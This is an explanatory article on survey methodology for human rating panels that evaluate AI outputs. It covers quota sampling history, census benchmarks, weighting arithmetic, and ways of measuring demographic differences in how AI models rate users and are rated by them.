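# Quotas and census weights in human rating panels that measure demographic differences in AI outputs

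## Raters, samples and census figures: what the terms mean

A rating panel is a group of people, called raters, who judge an AI model's outputs so that researchers can describe how the model behaves or how people see it. Companies and academics use panels for questions that have no answer key, such as whether a chatbot's reply is offensive or which of two replies is better. If researchers also want to know whether judgements differ between age groups, sexes or ethnic groups, they have to decide how many raters of each kind to recruit, and they often copy the proportions in the national census. But raters are often volunteers from online pools, and it is much less obvious what copying the census does for such a panel. Survey statisticians were already arguing about a version of this problem in the 1930s.

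### What raters do, and why it matters who they are

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States read the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad reply. The raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation by answering yes, no or unsure to 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the researchers recorded that rater as calling the conversation unsafe. Raters in other panels compare models directly. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people through Prolific, the online research platform where the three authors work. Each participant chatted with two unnamed models at once, then picked the better one or declared a tie.

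One conversation from the first of these projects shows that the choice of raters can decide whether a reply is flagged as unsafe. The user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot answers brightly that it will be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of 104 raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Nine of the 25 White raters (36%) called it unsafe, compared with 16 of the 23 Black raters (70%). These groups are too small to estimate the views of White and Black Americans in general, but a majority vote would have flagged the reply if only the Black raters had voted, and not if only the White raters had.

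Later and larger studies also find differences, but the trait that matters varies. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that harm scores for AI-generated images differed by raters' ethnicity and gender. Black raters gave an average score of 1.09 for harm to themselves, while White raters gave 0.70. Petrova and colleagues found age more important than ethnicity or politics. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over; in Britain it dropped from second to tenth. Raters' party matters when the subject is politics. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study that showed more than 10,000 Americans the replies of 24 models to political questions. Republicans and Democrats both perceived a left-wing lean, and Republicans perceived a stronger one.

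Raters from different demographic groups do not always answer differently. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly in the United States and Britain, chose the better of two actions in a series of written scenarios. Their tendency to favour a given trait was about the same in every recorded demographic group. Researchers therefore need to check for demographic differences in each task, and it would be a mistake to build a panel that assumes they exist.

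When groups disagree, the make-up of the panel affects any average of their ratings. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, point out that averaging or majority voting tends to reproduce the views of whichever groups supply the most raters. They add that US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, were whiter and younger than the country as a whole when the Pew Research Center studied them in 2016. Matching a panel to the census is an attempt to correct such imbalances.

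### The vocabulary

The target population is everyone the conclusion is about, such as all US adults or all adult users of one product. These groups can be very different, so a panel that suits one may be wrong for the other.

In a probability sample, every member of the target population has a known, non-zero chance of being invited. The chances need not be equal. A researcher who wants many people from a small group can invite them at four times the usual rate and correct for it afterwards, because the rate is known. Drawing such a sample requires a list of the population or a substitute, such as postal addresses or telephone numbers.

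An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed themselves up to take paid surveys or tasks. Nobody knows the chance that a given adult will join one. In *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling*, written for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Baker, Brick and colleagues (2013) think that samples of this general type probably give most of the target population no chance of being included. The word "panel" can also mean a rating panel, the few hundred or few thousand people who judge the outputs in one evaluation. These raters often come from an opt-in panel, which can have millions of members.

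A quota is a fixed number of places for people with given characteristics. Once the places for men over 55 are full, no more men over 55 can take part. Researchers can set quotas for one trait at a time or for cells, which are combinations of traits. Aroyo and colleagues crossed three age groups with four ethnic groups to get 12 cells, and aimed for 120 raters, ten per cell. This design was meant to provide enough raters in each group for comparisons, not to match the US population, which has a very different mix.

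Most people probably take "quota" to mean that the sample resembles the population. To build such a sample, the researcher needs a benchmark, which is the set of population figures to match, usually from a census or a large official survey. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) has a typical design. It compared eleven language models with people from an online pool in the United States and Germany, with roughly 500 people per task, in proportions that matched each country's population on traits such as age and gender.

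Researchers can also match a panel to the benchmark after collecting the ratings. They multiply each rater's answers by a number called a weight, which is larger for raters from underrepresented groups. Petrova and colleagues combined the two approaches by recruiting 22 demographic groups in roughly balanced numbers, then weighting the overall ranking to US and UK census figures.

Both of these 2026 papers call their samples "stratified", which can mislead because survey statisticians normally use the term for samples drawn at random within each group. On an opt-in platform, each group consists of whoever had signed up and took the job, so the accurate term is "quota sample".

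### How quota polling rose, fell and came back

American pollsters were using a similar method by the mid-1930s, with interviewers on foot. The American Historical Association's *Are Opinion Polls Useful?* (1946), a pamphlet for soldiers, explains the method under its older name, the "controlled sample". The polling organisation took the make-up of the country from the census and other sources. If a fifth of Americans were farmers, a fifth of the interviews had to be with farmers. The organisation then told each interviewer how many people of each type to find.

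Quota sampling had an early success in the 1936 US presidential election. The magazine *Literary Digest* mailed out 10 million ballots, got 2.3 million back and predicted the wrong winner. George Gallup predicted the correct winner with a far smaller quota sample.

*Revisiting Public Opinion in the 1930s and 1940s* (Berinsky, Powell and colleagues, 2011) compares the original data from more than 400 polls with the census. In 1940, about 11% of the population had at least some college education, compared with almost 30% of a typical Gallup sample. Education was not one of the quotas, and interviewers, who could choose anyone who met the quotas, preferred safe neighbourhoods and approachable people. Other gaps in the same polls were deliberate. A Gallup poll of December 1940 had 33% women and 3% African Americans, against 50% and 9% in the census, because Gallup wanted to predict elections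 and set the quotas by who usually voted. That benchmark is defensible for a forecast but bad for describing what Americans thought.

The statistician Jerzy Neyman described the general problem in 1934. Two Italian statisticians had picked a sample of Italy that matched the whole country well on the averages of seven chosen traits. Neyman observed that the sample often matched poorly on other traits, and even worse on anything more detailed than an average.

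In 1948, the three leading pollsters, Archibald Crossley, Gallup and Elmo Roper, all used quotas and all expected Thomas Dewey to beat President Harry Truman. *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls* reports that Truman had 45% in Crossley's poll, 44% in Gallup's and 38% in Roper's, but won with 50% of the vote. Dewey had 50% or more in all three polls and got 45%.

According to Baker and colleagues, the official review of the 1948 US election polls, by Frederick Mosteller and others, identified many sources of error and did not blame quotas as such for the wrong forecast. It found that interviewers working to quotas had picked somewhat richer and better educated people, which hurt Truman, but its main criticism was that a quota sample gives no measure of how reliable its own estimates are. CBS News goes further, saying that the review called for an end to quotas and for probability sampling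 throughout. Lusinchi, writing in *Annals of Science*, argues that the review committee drew attention away from the dispute over sampling, at a time when social scientists were fighting for a place in the planned National Science Foundation and could not risk a public row. Lusinchi also notes that Gallup's error had been larger in 1936, at about seven points. That error drew little criticism because Gallup had picked the right winner.

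Quota sampling's reputation suffered anyway. Gallup soon moved to probability methods, and other pollsters followed. Quotas survived in market research, and even the General Social Survey, a major academic survey in the United States, used them until 1977. From the 1970s, researchers could dial telephone numbers at random, which made probability samples fairly cheap, and for a couple of decades the debate seemed settled in favor of probability sampling.

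According to Baker and colleagues, the decline of telephone surveys reopened the debate over non-random sampling. Fewer people answered, many households gave up their landlines, and costs rose. The web was the obvious replacement, but there is no way to contact web users at random, so companies built pools of volunteers and used quotas to select from them. AAPOR's 2010 report on online panels already described quota sampling and demographically balanced selection as widespread, and AAPOR's *Data Quality Metrics for Online Samples* (2023) notes that sampling from online panels, including opt-in panels, had become increasingly common over the previous decade.

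In 1940 the interviewer decided whom to approach, whereas raters on an opt-in panel select themselves, first by joining and again by accepting a particular task. Interviewers' preference for pleasant streets therefore no longer shapes the sample, but volunteers' motives do. How accurate such panels are is a separate, empirical question.

### What random selection does that a quota cannot

Suppose a pollster in 1940 had drawn 1,000 adults by lottery from a complete list, and every one of them had answered. If 11% of adults had been to college, the sample would include about 110 of them, and in 95 draws out of 100 the number would fall between roughly 90 and 130. A sample with nearly 300 would be virtually impossible. This works even if the pollster never asks about education or suspects that it matters. Random selection also makes the sample approximately match the population on religion,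 patience, hours spent online and every other trait, including those nobody has thought of measuring, and the sample size determines how close the match is likely to be.

A quota matches the population more closely than random selection does on the traits the researcher specifies, because it fixes their numbers exactly. It also helps a little with related traits. For example, fixing the number of old people brings the number of retired people closer to the correct level. A quota doesn't correct for other differences between people who take part and people who don't, so the researcher has to assume that within each cell, both groups would rate the replies the same way on average.

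That assumption may be reasonable for some tasks, but it is worrying for AI outputs because the traits that predict a rating are often ones a census doesn't record. Fleisig and colleagues cite work on hate speech in which people's social media use and their opinion on whether toxic online content is a problem helped greatly to predict how they would label a post, while gender and education mattered little. People who sign up for online tasks could easily differ from their neighbours in both their social media use and their views on toxic content.

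Random selection relies on everyone who is invited answering. When most people decline, those who remain are partly self-selected, so a researcher with a probability sample also has to rely on assumptions. Baker and colleagues are clear that a probability sample does not guarantee a valid result. Probability and nonprobability samples differ in degree, although the difference can be large.

### An example with two groups

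In this invented example, a company wants to know what share of a country's adults find a fixed set of chatbot replies unacceptable. It recruits 1,000 raters from an opt-in panel, and each gives one verdict on the whole set. The country has two groups, P and Q, and P is underrepresented among the raters.

| | Group P | Group Q | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 20% | 80% | 100% |
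| Raters on the panel | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Share of the population who find the replies unacceptable | 40% | 30% | 32% |

The 32% is the population average, which the company would get if every adult rated the replies. It is the sum of 8 (20% of 40) and 24 (80% of 30).

If the raters on the panel object at the same rates as their groups, 40 of the 100 P raters and 270 of the 900 Q raters will object to the replies. That is 310 in 1,000, or 31%, which is one point too low because the panel has half as many P raters as P's share of the population requires. Quotas of 200 P raters and 800 Q raters would correct the error, as would weights that count each P rater twice and each Q rater slightly less than once. But either remedy works only if the 100 or 200 P raters, who signed up for paid online tasks, object at the same 40% rate as the rest of P, and census data can't show whether they do.

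## Deciding which difference to measure

Researchers use "demographic disparity" to mean several things. Two groups may judge the same replies differently. A model may give members of one group worse replies than members of another. An average rating may hide what a minority thinks, and a model that answers opinion questions may answer more like one group than another. Any of these can occur without the others. For example, a chatbot that gives everybody identical replies can still offend group P more than group Q, and a chatbot can give P's members worse medical advice even if P and Q fully agree about which advice is worse. Researchers should choose which of these to measure before recruiting a panel, because its make-up matters a lot for some of them and hardly at all for others.

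### Groups that judge the same outputs differently

Take a fixed set of outputs. Write $\mu_P$ for the average rating that all members of P would give it, and $\mu_Q$ for the same average in Q. The between-group difference is

$$D = \mu_P - \mu_Q$$

In the example of the company with 1,000 raters, 40% of P and 30% of Q find the replies unacceptable, so D is 10 points.

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) measured a difference of this kind for AI-generated images. Their main analysis used 637 raters, split about evenly among 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Each rater scored roughly 50 images for harm on a five-point scale, and each of the 30 groups covered nearly all of the 1,000 images. If one Black and one White rater score an image for harm to themselves, the Black rater's score tends to be higher, with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would mean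 no difference. The figure for women against men was 0.55. For raters aged 18 to 27 against those aged 44 and over, it was 0.503, which is statistically significant but too small to matter for most purposes. When raters instead estimated how harmful other people would find the image, the figure for Black against White raters fell to 0.53.

The team deliberately favoured images that earlier raters had disagreed about, so the difference across everything an image generator produces could well be smaller than these numbers.

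If the company's panel had 200 P raters and 800 Q raters instead of 100 and 900, the difference would still be 10 points, because the formula for D does not include the groups' shares of the panel. Weighting doesn't change D either, because if the company counts every P rater twice, the percentage of P raters who object stays the same.

The population average is another matter. If w is P's share, it is

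$$A = w\mu_P + (1-w)\mu_Q$$

That is why the company's result moved from 31% to 32% when P went from a tenth of the panel to a fifth. A company needs the right share for P only if it wants the population average. To measure the difference between groups, it needs enough P raters to estimate P's 40% precisely, and equal groups, like those in the image study, suit that purpose better than census proportions.

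### Averages that hide a minority

The distance between P's view and the population average follows from the same two formulas:

$$\mu_P - A = (1-w)D$$

If P differs from everyone else by 10 points and makes up 20% of the population, P is 8 points from the population average. If P made up only 10%, it would be 9 points away. For the same difference, a smaller group is further from the average because it contributes less to it.

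The census share matters here, but using it does not make the minority's objections any more visible. Suppose 70% of P and 30% of Q object to a reply. On a panel that matches the country, where P makes up 20% of raters, 38% of raters object and a majority vote passes the reply. Anyone who sees only the verdict won't learn that most of P objected. A panel with equal numbers from each group would have split evenly.

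Since many evaluations end in a pass or a fail, it can be more useful to count outputs than to average ratings. If $p_{P,i}$ is the share of P who object to output i, and $p_i$ is the share of the whole population who do, then

$$H_P = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[\,p_{P,i} > 0.5 \text{ and } p_i \le 0.5\,\right]$$

is the number of outputs that most of P reject and most people accept.

Rastogi and colleagues simulated something close to this. For each image, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everybody else, averaged each set and checked which average crossed the threshold for "unsafe". They kept the images on which the group and the others reached opposite verdicts in at least 50 of 100 runs. Of the 450 images that concerned bias, the South Asian, Latino and Black groups each flagged between 24 and 28 that the rest passed. But the rater pool had equal numbers from five ethnic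 groups. In a panel matched to the US census, White raters would make up most of the rest, and the counts would probably change.

The make-up of the panel also determines which groups count as the minority. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fitted rules to each demographic group's safety labels and compared them with rules fitted to the majority vote. For most groups, the rules identified material that the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. The rules captured fewer of these disagreements for Generation Z, graduates, women and White raters. Each of these was the majority group in its category, so its own votes had largely determined the majority label. Model rankings can have a similar problem. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) counts 14,266 votes from one ethnic group and 1,392 from another in the HUMAINE data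 of Petrova and colleagues, so a ranking by raw votes would mostly reflect the larger group.

Fleisig and colleagues raise two further problems. If only a few people rate each item, some items may have no rater with the relevant background. With five raters drawn at random from a population that is 20% P, about a third of the items will have no P rater (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The second problem is that a model's decisions affect some people more than others, and an average doesn't account for this. Census figures can't determine how much extra weight the most affected people should get. A researcher who cares about them should report their ratings separately.

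### The mix of people inside each group

All of this arithmetic relies on the P raters objecting at the same rate as the rest of P. They may not, and age is enough to show why. Suppose the two groups look like this:

| | Under 40 | 40 or over | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of P | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| P: find the replies unacceptable | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Share of Q | 75% | 25% | 100% |
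| Q: find the replies unacceptable | 25% | 45% | 30% |

Young people from P join the online pool more readily than older people from P, and 80% of the panel's P raters are under 40. P's figure is then 34% (80% of 30% plus 20% of 50%) instead of 40%. If the Q raters resemble Q, the difference between the groups falls from 10 points to 4. The company would conclude that the groups nearly agree, even if P made up exactly the right 20% of its panel.

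An overall quota for age may not help. In this country, 70% of adults across both groups are under 40. A panel of 200 P raters, 160 of them under 40, and 800 Q raters, 540 of them under 40, matches the census on group and on overall age. On that panel, 68 P raters (34%) and 252 Q raters (31.5%) object. That is 320 of 1,000 raters, which gives the correct population average of 32%, but the difference between the groups is 2.5 points, a quarter of its true size.

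This happens because P has too many young raters and Q has too few. Age shifts the answers by the same 20 points in both groups, so the two errors cancel when the company adds the groups together but reinforce each other when it subtracts one group from the other. I would not expect errors in real data to cancel so neatly, but a panel that estimates the average well enough can still be useless for estimating the difference.

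The company can correct this by matching age within each group, by quota or by weight. If it gives each P rater under 40 a weight of 0.625 and each older P rater a weight of 2.5, P's figure returns to 40%. It can do the same for any trait that it has recorded for its raters and that the benchmark breaks down by group, which excludes traits such as time spent online.

Age also complicates the meaning of a correct difference. The 10 points between P and Q are a raw difference, which compares the groups as they are. Yet at any given age P is only 5 points above Q, and the other 5 points arise because P is older. An adjusted difference compares like with like:

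$$D_{\text{adj}} = \sum_a k_a\,(\mu_{P,a} - \mu_{Q,a})$$

Here a runs over the age groups, and $k_a$ is a single age mix applied to both P and Q. In this example the answer is 5 points whatever the mix. If the gap were wider among older people, the choice of mix would matter, and the researcher would have to state it.

A company deciding whether its chatbot is fit for P's members wants the raw difference, because their being older may explain the offense they take but doesn't lessen it. The adjusted difference is for a researcher who wants to know whether something other than age separates the groups. It also depends less on the panel's makeup. The lopsided panel of 200 and 800 still gives the correct 5 points, because each comparison is between people in the same age group.

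Adjusting for education is harder to justify. If poverty or discrimination kept many of P's members out of university, then education is part of how their lives differ from those of Q's members, and adjusting for it removes some of what the researcher set out to measure. The 0.57 for Black and White raters of images is an adjusted figure, since Rastogi and colleagues controlled for raters' other demographics and the image's topic. The raw difference between the two populations could be larger or smaller.

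### Models that treat users differently

If every rater reads the same replies, the ratings contain no information about whether the model would have replied differently to someone else. To find that out, researchers have to vary the user. The usual method is a matched-prompt test, which sends the model the same request several times and changes only a cue to who is asking:

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[s\big(M(x_i, c_P)\big) - s\big(M(x_i, c_Q)\big)\Big]$$

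In this formula, $x_i$ is a request, $c_P$ and $c_Q$ are cues that suggest a user from P or Q, M is the model's reply, and s is a score for that reply.

OpenAI ran a test of this type on its GPT-5.6 models in 2026. The user first gives a name more common among men, such as Brian, or among women, such as Ashley, and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." Another model, GPT-4o, rates the pairs of replies for harmful stereotyping. OpenAI chose the test's more than 600 prompts because they had produced a lot of bias in an earlier model. Other researchers describe the user outright. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment that put short biographies before factual questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama 3 model all answered less accurately when the biography suggested little education, weak English or a home outside the United States.

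The choice of cue matters a lot. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models. The prompts asked for advice on health, salaries and the law, in cases where the right answer does not depend on race or gender. The researchers signalled race in four ways: a first name, a translation into African American English, an earlier conversation by a real person from the group, or a plain note such as "User is a Black male".

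In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave racial differences in opposite directions, with margins of error that did not overlap. A test with a single cue would have given a different direction from most cues 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. The answers for Black and White users under the same cue were more alike than the answers for Black users under different cues.

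One reason is that a cue conveys more than race. Dialect, for example, also changes the wording of the request. OLMo 2, one of the open models, never identified a user writing in African American English as Black, but dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. A test with names therefore measures only the effect of names, and Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting a separate result for each.

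Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, had earlier used real conversations as the cue. They followed each conversation with an identical question and compared the answers by the user's ethnicity, gender and age. Llama 3 answered Black and White users significantly differently on a little under half of the medical questions, and overall it was more likely to tell Black users to seek care. The team had picked the medical questions on which each model was least certain, so ordinary questions would probably show less difference. Tonneau and colleagues used conversations from the same source, among others, with different models, and found that average outcomes for Black and White users were mostly close to equal.

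Matched prompts also leave out differences in what people ask for, which are a large part of real use. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) collected 6,482 prompts that people in Britain and the United States had already sent to chatbots. People who placed themselves near the bottom of the social ladder wrote 27 words per prompt on average, against 18 for those near the top. Those near the bottom also used chatbots more for brainstorming and general knowledge, and less for writing and coding. If a model handles general knowledge badly, poorer users will get worse answers, but a matched test will miss this because both versions of each request are equally hard. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that on the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, what users brought to the conversation changed the replies more than who they were.

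To measure this wider difference, the researcher collects prompts from each group and compares the average score of the replies to P's prompts with the average for Q's. This gives the raw difference in treatment, which the matched test adjusts for the request. One compromise, used in *Safer for Whom?* (2026), is to attach invented user biographies to real questions from an eating disorder forum, which keeps the requests realistic while varying the user.

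Recruiting raters by quota provides neither kind of prompt. If the score is a dollar salary or a yes-or-no answer, the test needs no raters. If people have to judge quality, the same raters should score the replies to both groups without knowing which group each reply was for. The mix within each group then matters for the people who wrote the prompts rather than for the raters. If mostly young members of P wrote that group's prompts, the results will mainly show how the model treats young members of P.

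In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people held conversations on topics they chose and scored the replies of up to four models. Some of the British and American samples were matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. This design is good for learning what people want to discuss. But if one group gives lower scores, its members may have asked harder questions, received worse replies or applied stricter standards, and matching the census does not separate these causes. A cleaner design would have raters from both groups score the replies to both groups' prompts. Differences between the groups' scores for the same replies would then estimate D, and differences between the same raters' scores for the two sets of replies would estimate unequal treatment.

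### Models whose opinions lie nearer to one group's

Researchers can also put survey questions to a model and compare its answers with those of real respondents. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, use a standard measure of closeness. In its usual form, the alignment between model M and group G over a set of questions is

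$$L(M,G) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left[1 - \frac{W\big(D_M(q),\,D_G(q)\big)}{N-1}\right]$$

where Q is here the set of questions, N is the number of possible answers, and $D_M$ and $D_G$ are the shares of the model's and the group's answers that fall on each option. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the least movement that would turn one set of shares into the other, counting one unit for each step between neighbouring answers. The disparity between two groups is L for one minus L for the other.

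The paper illustrates the calculation with a question about trust in doctors and nurses, which has four answers from "a lot" to "not at all". The model's shares are 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%, and the public's are 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%. Turning the model's shares into the public's means moving 35% of the answers from the first option to the second, 5% from the second to the third and 15% from the third to the fourth, so W is 0.55. Dividing W by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment of 0.82.

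The measure compares whole distributions because members of a group disagree with one another. Kambhatla and colleagues criticise studies that give each group a single majority answer. Their results also vary with how the model's answers are obtained. On a survey about science and health, Claude 3.5 had an alignment of 60% when the researchers asked it repeatedly for one answer and counted the results, and 89% when they asked it to estimate the percentages directly. A gap of a few points between two groups would therefore need checking under more than one method.

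*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models' answers tended to be closer to public opinion in countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile than in Myanmar or Egypt. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) made a similar comparison for reward models, which score replies during chatbot training. It found that demographic groups, ranked by how close their opinions were to the model's, came in roughly the same order for every reward model tested.

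This quantity depends on the survey's respondents. As with D, the groups' shares of the sample don't affect a comparison of P with Q, but the mix of people within each group does. The shares also matter if the researcher compares a group with all respondents together, because a group that supplies most of the sample will almost necessarily be close to the overall result. Nobody has to rate any outputs, so a researcher can often use an existing survey based on a probability sample, which is seldom possible for ratings of a new model's replies.

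## Choosing the population figures to match

To calculate a population average from group ratings, the company in the earlier examples needed to know that group P makes up 20% of adults. For a real group in the United States, it could find the share in the census held every ten years, the annual population estimates that update the census, or the American Community Survey (ACS), a very large survey that runs all year. The three sources give similar shares for large groups, but their agreement is weak evidence that the shares are right, because the Census Bureau bases the estimates on the census and adjusts the ACS to fit the estimates.

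### How the official sources depend on each other

The census is meant to count everyone, but its form is short. The 2020 form covered age, sex, race, Hispanic origin and a few facts about the household, but not education or income. Its age figures are also increasingly out of date, since people who were 25 to 34 in April 2020 are now 31 to 41.

The Census Bureau's annual estimates address the staleness by starting from a base population, normally taken from the last census, and estimating how the population has changed since. *Quality of the Population Estimates in Danger After 2030* (Vink, 2026) shows how far off these estimates can be after a decade. Just before the 2020 census results came out, the Bureau estimated that New York City had 8.25 million residents, of whom 1.24 million were Black and not Hispanic. It later revised the figures for the same date to 8.75 million and 1.40 million.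 The revision raised the number of non-Hispanic Black residents by 13%, but their share of the city, which is all a panel needs, rose only from 15% to 16%.

According to Gooding in *American Community Survey Program Updates*, the ACS samples about 3.5 million addresses and asks about far more topics, over 40 in all, including education, income and language. The Bureau publishes one-year estimates for places with at least 65,000 people, and five-year estimates that pool five years of answers to cover smaller places and groups.

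The Census Bureau's *Population Controls and Other Methodology for the 2024 ACS 1-Year Estimates* explains that the Bureau weights the survey's answers to agree with its population estimates. This is roughly what a researcher does with a rating panel, except that the ACS picks addresses at random and the law requires people to answer. The ACS figures for age, sex, race and Hispanic origin therefore largely reproduce the population estimates, including any errors in them. The survey adds new information on other characteristics, such as how many people in each group have a degree. The Current Population Survey, the source of the US unemployment rate, relies on the same estimates, as *Effect of Vintage 2025 Population Controls* (2026) describes. Agreement between the two surveys about the size of an ethnic group is therefore not independent evidence that the figure is correct.

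A large revision to the population total can have little effect on group shares. For 2024 the Bureau adopted a better method of estimating migration, which added about 5 million people, or about 1.5% of the population. Even if all of them had belonged to one ethnic group, its share would have risen by less than 1.5 percentage points. The Bureau advises users to compare percentages rather than totals, which suits panel builders because quotas and weights depend on percentages.

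Response rates to the ACS are a bigger worry, because they have been lower in the 2020s than in the 2010s. The Bureau checked administrative records and found that the people who responded in 2024 were not very different from those who responded in 2023. But that check would miss any bias that was the same in both years.

### Separate totals and joint tables

One of the earlier panels matched the country on group and on age and still got the difference between P and Q badly wrong. Its builders knew that 20% of adults belong to P and that 70% of adults are under 40, but those separate totals are consistent with any share of P being under 40, from none to all. Only a joint table, which breaks down age within each group, gives the real share, which is half.

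The gap widens quickly as a researcher adds traits. Five ethnic groups, six age groups and two sexes make 60 cells. The 60 shares must add up to 100%, so the researcher needs 59 numbers to determine them all. Separate totals for ethnicity, age and sex provide only ten independent numbers (4 + 5 + 1).

The Census Bureau publishes joint population estimates for age, sex, race and Hispanic origin, so researchers have little excuse for using separate totals for these traits. When education or income is involved, the best source is often the ACS microdata, a file of anonymous individual records with their weights. A researcher can use it to estimate, say, the number of Asian women under 35 with a degree, even if no published table gives that figure. The Bureau offers the files for download and has an online tool for quick counts.

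### Traits no census records

The US census doesn't collect data on party or religion, so matching a panel on either requires a poll. The Pew Research Center runs the National Public Opinion Reference Survey partly for this purpose, inviting people at randomly chosen addresses. Researchers who can match on past vote instead of party can also use election results, although these cover only people who voted.

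A poll has its own margin of error. If 45% of 5,000 respondents are Republicans, the margin is about 1.4 points either way, before allowing for weighting. That is precise enough for one overall total, but a joint table of party by ethnicity is much less precise. With 600 Black respondents, the margin for a similar percentage is about 4 points. Party also changes faster than age structure, so the poll should be recent. Polls differ in whether they count independents who lean towards a party as its supporters, so the panel has to ask raters about party in the same way the poll did.

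### Matching the right people

An accurate census table can still cover the wrong population. In the 2020 census, 18.7% of US residents were Hispanic, but only 16.8% of adults were, because Hispanic Americans are younger on average. A panel of 1,000 adults matched to the table for all residents would have 187 Hispanic raters instead of 168. Tables for adults are easy to find, so this mistake is easy to avoid. Figures for citizens are also available, because the American Community Survey records citizenship.

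A researcher who matches an online rating panel to all adults is treating the raters as stand-ins for people who never use the internet. It may be more honest to make online adults the target population and match the panel to them. The ACS asks whether a household has internet access, but this isn't quite the same as whether each person in it goes online.

Most difficult of all are the users of one product. A company may know how many people use its chatbot without knowing their ethnicity or education. It can estimate the mix if a good survey has asked people in each group whether they use the product. If $u_P$ and $u_Q$ are the shares of P and Q who use it, then P's share of the users is

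$$w_{\text{users}} = \frac{w\,u_P}{w\,u_P + (1-w)\,u_Q}$$

Suppose 60% of P and 40% of Q use the chatbot. P is 20% of adults but 27% of users (12 of the 44 users per 100 adults). If users object to the replies at the same rates as the rest of their groups, the average objection rate is 32.7% among users and 32% among all adults. The choice of population hardly matters here, but the assumption about users could matter much more, since people who find the replies unacceptable may well have stopped using the chatbot.

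### Matching the right categories

Race and Hispanic origin cause a different kind of mismatch. The 2020 census asked about them in two questions, first whether a person is Hispanic and then which race or races the person belongs to. As a result there are at least three official figures for the White share of the population in 2020:

| Definition | Share of residents |
|---|---|
| White and no other race, not Hispanic | 57.8% |
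| White and no other race, Hispanic or not | 61.6% |
| White, alone or with another race | 71.0% |

A panel of 1,000 would need 578, 616 or 710 White raters, depending on which row of the table it uses. Each number is correct if the panel classifies its raters by that row's definition.

The census asks about race and Hispanic origin in two separate questions, but many questionnaires use a single question with "White" and "Hispanic" as alternatives. Someone who would have said yes to both in the census has to choose one. If some choose "White", they fill places calculated for White people who aren't Hispanic, and the panel and population figures no longer describe the same groups. Federal standards adopted in 2024 also replace the two questions with one, but they let people choose several answers, and the ACS tables published so far still use two questions. The safest course is to ask raters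 the benchmark's exact questions and not to rely on the categories that a recruitment platform such as Prolific has on file.

Some groups have no official count. The Census Bureau's *Tip Sheet Number 3* (2026) announces new ACS tables on same-sex couple households, but these tables can't show how many adults are gay because they leave out people who are single or live apart from a partner. Most federal tables have included Americans with roots in the Middle East or North Africa in the White category.

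Without official figures on gay adults, a researcher can still compare gay raters with others but has no good way to check whether the gay raters have the right mix of ages and education. The best available substitute is a large probability survey that asks about sexual orientation.

### The changes to US data in 2026

Two decisions in 2026 have made people doubt whether US census data will remain usable as a benchmark. The decisions have small effects on panels built now but could have large effects after 2030, especially for race and ethnicity.

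The first was an order on 4 June from the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, about how the Bureau protects people's privacy. If a neighbourhood has only one Asian woman over 75, a detailed table could reveal to her neighbours whether she is poor. For decades the Bureau prevented this partly by altering the data slightly. It swapped the records of similar households, and in the 2020 census it added small random amounts to many of the counts. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) calls these methods "noise infusion" and says the order bans them in new products. The Bureau must now use broader categories or rounding, or withhold figures as a last resort.

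The government's reason is accuracy, and the Bureau says that noise had led to concerns that its statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports a further argument from a public session with the Bureau's leaders in August, that users can see when a figure is rounded or missing but not when noise has been added.

Critics reply that rounding distorts figures too. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (Association of Public Data Users, 2026) argues that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding, and that the order will mean less privacy, less usable data, or both. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) adds that officials at the August session defended the order with anecdotes and no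 robust research. The privacy risk is real, however, since the Bureau's own tests found that outsiders could identify more than 52 million people in the 2010 census by linking its records to commercial data, according to *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026).

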